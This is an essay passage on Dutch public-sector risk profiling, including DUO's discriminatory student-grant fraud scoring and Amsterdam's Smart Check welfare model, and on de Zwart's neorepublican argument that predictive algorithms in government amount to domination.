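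DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. In 2024 a vocational student received €296.51 a month, against €90.85 for one living at home, so there was a reason to register at a false address. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) describes how the agency looked for such students between 2012 and June 2023. It used a rule-based system that gave each student up to 180 points on three criteria:

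| Criterion | What raised the score |
|---|---|
| Age | Being younger |
| Distance | Living close to one's parents |
| Education | Multiplier of 1.2 for the two lowest vocational levels, 1.1 for the two higher ones, 1 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university |

A student at the lowest vocational levels thus got a risk score one and a half times as high as a university student of the same age who lived equally far from home. DUO's staff then chose which students to visit, mostly from the three highest risk categories. They considered, for instance, whether a student lived with a relative or in a crowded home, and they skipped students in student housing.

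Inspectors arrived unannounced and could ask students to open cupboards and show their clothes and toiletries. DUO only had to make it plausible that a student did not live at the registered address, not prove that the student lived with their parents. Students then had to repay about €2,000 for each year, and DUO could add a fine of up to half that amount for a first offence.

In June 2023 journalists asked 32 lawyers about the students they had represented against DUO. Of 376 clients, 367 had a migration background. The figure covers only students who had found one of these lawyers, and the lawyers themselves judged who had a migration background. Press reports have since applied it too broadly. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, for example, extends it to all court cases about the grant.

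Better figures came in 2024, when DUO obtained aggregated data from Statistics Netherlands on students' origins in five of the years from 2014 to 2022 (*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, 2025). They showed that the algorithm disproportionately placed students with a non-European migration background in the high-risk categories. Among students with low scores, inspectors also visited those with this background more often than others, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The points system can't explain that difference, which suggests that selection by staff added to the bias.

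DUO could not justify the disadvantage. Its staff had designed the profile from "experiences" and "common sense", and the agency never evaluated it. Without evidence that the criteria were good at finding fraud, DUO could hardly argue they were necessary.

Amnesty International found that employees and lawyers had raised concerns over the years about bias in the system, and that DUO did not investigate them properly. This finding fits de Zwart's remark about political will better than it fits Palmer's half-hour.

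The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024 and sent letters to about 5,000 students whom inspectors had visited since 2019. Ghizlan, a former student, later told Amnesty that the apology "won't give me my years back". The education minister then announced in November 2024 that DUO would reverse all decisions since 2012 that were based on the profile and repay the students. The government set aside €61 million for this.

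### Are officials any fairer?

Defenders of risk models reply that people can measure and correct a model's bias, whereas they can barely see an official's. Hiemstra, Cassel and colleagues found some support for this when they reviewed 41 articles on hiring algorithms from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the algorithms may discriminate less than some other selection methods, though the evidence was too thin to confirm it. But Cynthia Liem, a co-author of the review, said at the panel with Pocornie that she declines to build algorithms for screening applicants because she doesn't think anyone can make them neutral. The DUO figures also support the defenders' argument, since bias remained where the score did not call for a visit.

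De Zwart and Wiggers accept the point about measuring but answer that any bias left after correction becomes systematic and grows with the product's use. A flawed rule affects every applicant, not only those who reach one prejudiced recruiter's desk. They add that statistical corrections protect a group on average but may not help a particular person in it.

The argument from scale is weaker than it sounds, because a correction to an algorithm also reaches everyone, and changing one multiplier is easier than retraining a thousand recruiters. The outcome depends on whether anyone looks for the error, and at DUO nobody did for eleven years.

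Unlike employers, fraud investigators can also choose people at random. The minister ordered DUO to do this in June 2023. Random checks give every student the same chance of a visit and can show how common fraud is in each group. They may waste more visits than a good profile would, but DUO had never shown that its profile was good. A corrected profile should have to outperform random selection by enough to justify any remaining difference between groups.

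### What the law protects in 2026

Dutch law prohibits discriminatory profiling, but not risk profiling as such. The constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights prohibit discrimination by the state, and the Dutch Equal Treatment Act covers racial discrimination in social security. Under EU law on racial equality, once someone presents facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it. This rule helped Pocornie at first.

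The human rights institute's decisions are not binding, and it can't impose fines or award damages, according to Cursor's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*. But courts can overturn an agency's decisions. In October 2024, a district court annulled DUO's withdrawal of a student's grant because the agency had used a discriminatory profile to select the student. Amnesty International found no sign that judges had actively investigated the profile before then, and students could hardly challenge criteria they didn't know about.

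The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. It is uncertain whether this restriction applied to DUO, because its staff picked the addresses and judged the results. The Dutch Data Protection Authority nevertheless found in November 2024 that DUO had violated the regulation, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*.

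The EU's AI Act classes many systems for granting benefits, selecting job applicants and monitoring exams as high-risk. Their makers and users must manage risks, check data and arrange human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. They would apply to hiring software that learns from past employees, but they may not cover a system like DUO's, a crude table of multipliers that sends inspectors to students' homes. The Act is not meant to cover systems that merely carry out rules written entirely by people, and DUO's looks like one of those.

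Amnesty International wants a law that bans risk profiling unless an agency can guarantee that it doesn't discriminate. A state commission on discrimination and racism went further in June 2026 with non-binding advice to the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services, citing DUO (Advalvas, *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude*, 2026). The highest Dutch court for benefit cases ruled in 2015 that municipalities may use risk profiles to decide whom to check, partly because it saves money.

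## Prediction as domination: his argument from political freedom

De Zwart's third criticism is that a government that acts on learned predictions about its citizens has a power over them that they cannot control, and that this alone makes them less free. The criticism would apply even if the models were accurate and treated every group alike. Whether he is right depends on what freedom is, a subject he first took up in connection with Google.

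### Why leaving Google felt like freedom

In his 2018 paper *Freedom From Domination and Our Technological Predicament*, De Zwart describes how he stopped using Google's services in early 2014. His emails became harder to find, he had to maintain his own software, and he was probably less safe from hackers. He still felt liberated, and wanted to know why.

The usual definition of political freedom doesn't explain it. In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described negative liberty as the area within which people can act without others obstructing them. Google had not obstructed de Zwart, and he lost options by leaving.

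Skinner and Pettit define freedom as non-domination instead. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives an order. The slave is still dominated, because the master could start interfering at any moment and the slave would have no say in it. Pettit sets three conditions for domination: the powerful party can interfere, it can do so arbitrarily, and the interference concerns choices that the other person is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to respect the interests of those affected. A tax office under laws that citizens control therefore interferes without dominating.

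De Zwart argued that Google and Facebook have this kind of power over their users. Facebook's researchers had reported, for example, that a single message shown to 61 million people during the 2010 American congressional elections produced about 340,000 extra votes. He worried less about the experiment than about the company's ability to do this whenever it liked, mostly without users noticing.

The political philosopher Matthew Kramer objects to this view with a story about a friendly giant who is stronger, faster and cleverer than everyone else in his community. The giant could easily rule it, but he loathes the idea and goes to live alone in a cave. Kramer thinks the giant makes nobody less free, because people lose freedom only in proportion to how likely interference is. De Zwart sides with the republicans, who accept the odd conclusion that the giant still makes his neighbours unfree.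 Skinner holds that living subject to arbitrary power makes people unfree, whether or not anyone uses that power. Pettit grants that the neighbours may feel relieved when the giant moves to his cave, but says the move gives them no reason to think they are freer than before.

That reply mostly restates the definition, and a reader who finds the giant harmless will probably still think so. The dispute matters less for welfare fraud, however. Unlike the giant, who keeps to himself, a benefits agency investigates people every week, and Kramer could agree that it makes likely targets less free. The two theories differ on whether it also makes people less free when it scores them and then leaves them alone.

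De Zwart said in a footnote that his paper doesn't cover the power governments gain from data, and his argument doesn't automatically apply to governments. The state's power is harder to escape, since a welfare claimant can't leave the state as de Zwart left Google. But he objected to technology companies governing people's lives without constitutional controls, and a Dutch government agency is subject to elections, legislation and courts. To show that such an agency dominates citizens by predicting their behaviour, he has to show that its predictions escape those controls.

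### The argument against predictive optimization

De Zwart tried to show this in "AI Prediction as Domination in Public Institutions". *Technology and Freedom* (2025), a conference programme page from ECPR, a European association of political scientists, lists the paper for a panel on 28 August 2025. Participants could get the full paper through the conference app, but only the abstract is openly available. It gives the steps of the argument but little of the reasoning behind them.

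De Zwart begins by distinguishing rule-based systems from example-based systems, his term for machine learning. Officials who apply a rule-based system can appeal to written criteria that someone had the authority to adopt. In an example-based system, the authority comes from statistical patterns in past cases.

He then grants that all profiling by public authorities creates an imbalance of power, including profiling with written rules. Example-based predictive optimization is worse, he argues, because it is inherently opaque and resists contestation, a citizen's practical ability to challenge a decision and the reasons for it. He names three problems:

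- **No common knowledge of the reasons.** A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. A claimant and an official can both point to a published income limit. With a learned score, possibly neither of them knows why it is high. De Zwart calls this absence "unavoidable".
- **Depoliticized government.** Whether single parents should face more checks is a political matter. If a model gives them higher scores because of a pattern in old files, the policy changes without anyone having voted for it, and specialists end up running what politicians should debate.
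- **No meaningful contestation.** In the 2018 paper, de Zwart took from Pettit the requirement that citizens have a basis for challenging a decision, a channel for doing so and a forum that hears them. A right of appeal supplies the channel and the forum. People who can't learn the reasons have no basis.

He concludes that public institutions should prefer rule-based systems, particularly when the stakes are high. He sees promise in research on interpretable machine learning, specifically in reducing complex models to simpler rules. But he concedes that rules may not be enough for democratic legitimacy, especially because human behaviour is so unpredictable.

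The hope for interpretable models is in tension with the rest of the argument. If researchers can turn a learned model into a short list of rules without losing much accuracy, the model didn't have to be opaque. The argument would then apply only to models that nobody has simplified, rather than to machine learning in general.

### What two claimants can contest

Suppose a city refuses income support to anyone who earns more than €1,300 a month. It turns down one claimant who earned €1,340. Another claimant earned less than the limit, but the city investigates him because a machine-learning model gave him a risk score of 0.61, above the city's threshold of 0.56.

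| Point in dispute | Claimant over the income limit | Claimant with the high score |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | She can show that €100 was a one-off back payment | He can correct wrong data, if he knows which data the model used |
| The meaning of the criterion | She can argue that a travel allowance is not income | There is no wording to interpret |
| The reason for it | The city must explain why it set the limit at €1,300 | The city can say only that similar files often contained errors |
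| Changing it | She can ask the council to raise the limit | He can ask the council to drop the model, but can hardly name the part that harmed him |

If all his data are correct, the second claimant can't effectively challenge the decision to investigate him. He can prove that his application is honest, which ends the investigation but doesn't show that it was wrong to start one. To show that the model works badly, he would need other people's files.

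The comparison makes rules look better than they are, though, because it sets a formal refusal, which comes with reasons and a right of appeal, against an earlier step. A flag only starts an investigation, and the person may never hear of it. Someone flagged by a secret written rule, as DUO's students were, is no better off than the man with the score. The contrast is fairer where a written rule settles the outcome, because a claimant who knows the rule can redo the calculation. For example, the Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes a municipal system that checks claimants' wage data against fixed rules and then either deducts the income from the benefit or passes the case to an employee.

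### A ruinous rule and a secret model

The childcare benefits scandal is the hardest Dutch case for de Zwart's preference for explicit rules over machine learning. The risk model learned from examples, but the strict repayment rule that ruined families was adopted by people and could be stated in one sentence. A ban on machine learning would have left that rule in place. Parents could appeal to the courts, but judges kept ruling against them.

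De Zwart could reply in two ways. For Pettit, interference that follows a rule is legitimate only if it also respects the interests of the people affected, and demanding €10,000 over a gap of €500 plainly did not. This fits de Zwart's concession that rules can fail too. He could also point out that the rule was eventually dropped after people who could see what it was had argued against it. Nobody outside the department could have argued that way against the weights in its risk model. Still, the rule stood for years, and in the meantime being able to name the cause of their ruin did little to help the parents.

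A different difficulty is that SyRI failed de Zwart's own test, on both common knowledge and contestation, even though its model was probably rule-based. Because the State kept the model secret, outsiders could contest it no better than one produced by machine learning.

He can answer that secrecy is a choice, which parliament or a court can reverse, whereas a complex learned model may still be impossible to understand after it is published. That difference is real, but secrecy has caused more of the harm in the known Dutch cases, and its remedy is the same for both kinds of system. The government has made some progress. By April 2026, more than 500 public organisations had described over 1,300 algorithms in the register, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). Citizens can learn from an entry that a system exists and roughly how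 it works, but not why it flagged them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check comes closest to the kind of learned model that de Zwart hopes for. Amsterdam developed it to choose which welfare applications to examine more closely, a first screening that staff had done until then. It is probably the Amsterdam algorithm that he attributed in the 2024 podcast to data scientists looking for a problem. But officials had better reasons than that, according to the city's documents. They wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, part of a 2025 investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes what happened.

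The city used an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up, so users can see how much each feature raised or lowered a score. Smart Check used fifteen features, none of them a legally protected characteristic such as gender or ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

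Its training data were past investigations. More than half of those cases carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas staff had flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients, and the city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. Officials then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the first version differed in several ways:

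| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. No adjustment can equalise all the measures if the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that it wrongly flagged, because needless investigations hurt people. It changed the weight given to past cases depending on whether the applicant had a Western nationality, and most of the gap in wrongful flags disappeared. But the adjustment made things worse for parents who care for children full-time.

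Smart Check screened all incoming applications from June to August 2023, though the register dates the pilot from April to July. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Smart Check led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than the staff at finding applications that needed one. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, which the city could have fixed, but that doesn't explain the reversed bias. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

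The outcome only partly supports de Zwart. Smart Check weakens his claim that learned systems necessarily hide their reasons, since the city could have told applicants which features had raised their score. But that would not have told them why a feature ought to count against them. The reason depended on the judgements of earlier caseworkers, which the city itself considered subjective, and turning the model into a short list of rules would not have changed this. The city discovered the bias by comparing results across groups, not by interpreting the model, and an agency can make the same comparison with a model that nobody understands.

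The record on depoliticization is mixed as well. Choosing between the four measures in the table is a political decision that looks like a statistical one. In Amsterdam, at least, officials made the choice explicit and explained it, and a citizen council on work and income gave input on the design, according to Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Slimme Check* (2024). Caseworkers who screen applications by intuition also decide who bears the burden of mistakes, but they don't have to state their choice.

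### Are officials' hunches any better?

De Zwart compares learned models with written rules, but Smart Check replaced human judgement. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue from the same neorepublican theory that replacing human judgement with software can make citizens freer. Their example is a police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Courts often defer to the officer, so the citizen depends on that officer's will, even in a democracy with a complaints procedure. Software has no will or moods, and nobody has to please it. Since Pettit requires a dominator to be an agent, a program cannot dominate anyone.

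An agency can dominate people through a program. Sparks and Jayaram accept that a system may simply transmit the will of whoever installed it. They say a system avoids this if the people's representatives introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept as relevant. De Zwart can adopt these conditions and argue that learned scores fail them. A city can restrict a model to acceptable features, as Amsterdam tried to do, but nobody decides how much each feature should count or gives a reason for that weight.

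De Zwart can add that a citizen may demand an explanation from an official and blame the official for a bad one. Sparks and Jayaram partly share this concern. They suggest that a democratic community may need decision-makers who are open to blame and resentment, and that automation makes such people harder to find. But the reason an official gives may not be the real one, and Amsterdam's staff, too, wrongly investigated women more often than men. The objection therefore works against anyone who would scrap a model and go back to hunches. It doesn't apply to de Zwart's stated preference for rules, although he still has to explain how to decide cases that no rule can settle in advance.

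*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* challenges the premise about opacity more directly, arguing that opaque government by algorithm is illegitimate only because it leads to violations of people's rights, not because of the opacity itself. Someone who takes this view would ask de Zwart which rights a well-tested but opaque model violates. He would have to answer that being at the mercy of a power one can't check is already a loss of freedom. This answer relies on the same idea of freedom as the friendly giant example, so anyone who sided with Kramer about the giant will not be persuaded.

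Algorithms can also strengthen citizens against the state. *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* (2020) argues that government by algorithm can both free and enslave people. Dunleavy and Margetts, in *'Digital citizen vigilance' makes republican theory real*, point out that people can now use AI to collect and analyse government documents and back up their complaints in ways that officials find hard to ignore. De Zwart can welcome this without changing his argument, because he objects to predictions by public institutions, not to computers. But such tools help little when the agency keeps the relevant documents secret.

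### Where other critics place the problem

Daniela Tafani goes further than de Zwart. In *Do Ai Systems have Politics?*, she calls predictive optimization harmful in a way that cannot be fixed and holds that no technical design choice can change its political character. On that view, making the models interpretable would not solve the problem.

Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, uses neorepublican theory as de Zwart does, but traces the problem more to the law surrounding AI systems than to how they work. Maas argues that explanations are necessary for accountability but not enough, because a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when and why he will interfere with them is still a dictator. Citizens also need legal powers that force developers and agencies to take their input into account. *Digital Domination* (2025) likewise argues that people are truly free only if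 they can hold both algorithms and their developers accountable.

Maas's account fits the Dutch cases better because it applies equally to a written rule that ruins families, a secret points system and a learned score. It also implies that applicants in Amsterdam were dominated even though the case ended well, because they depended on the city's goodwill. The city released its documents to Lighthouse Reports at once and ran extra tests for the journalists, who had fought for more than a year to get comparable material elsewhere. It then stopped the project of its own accord.
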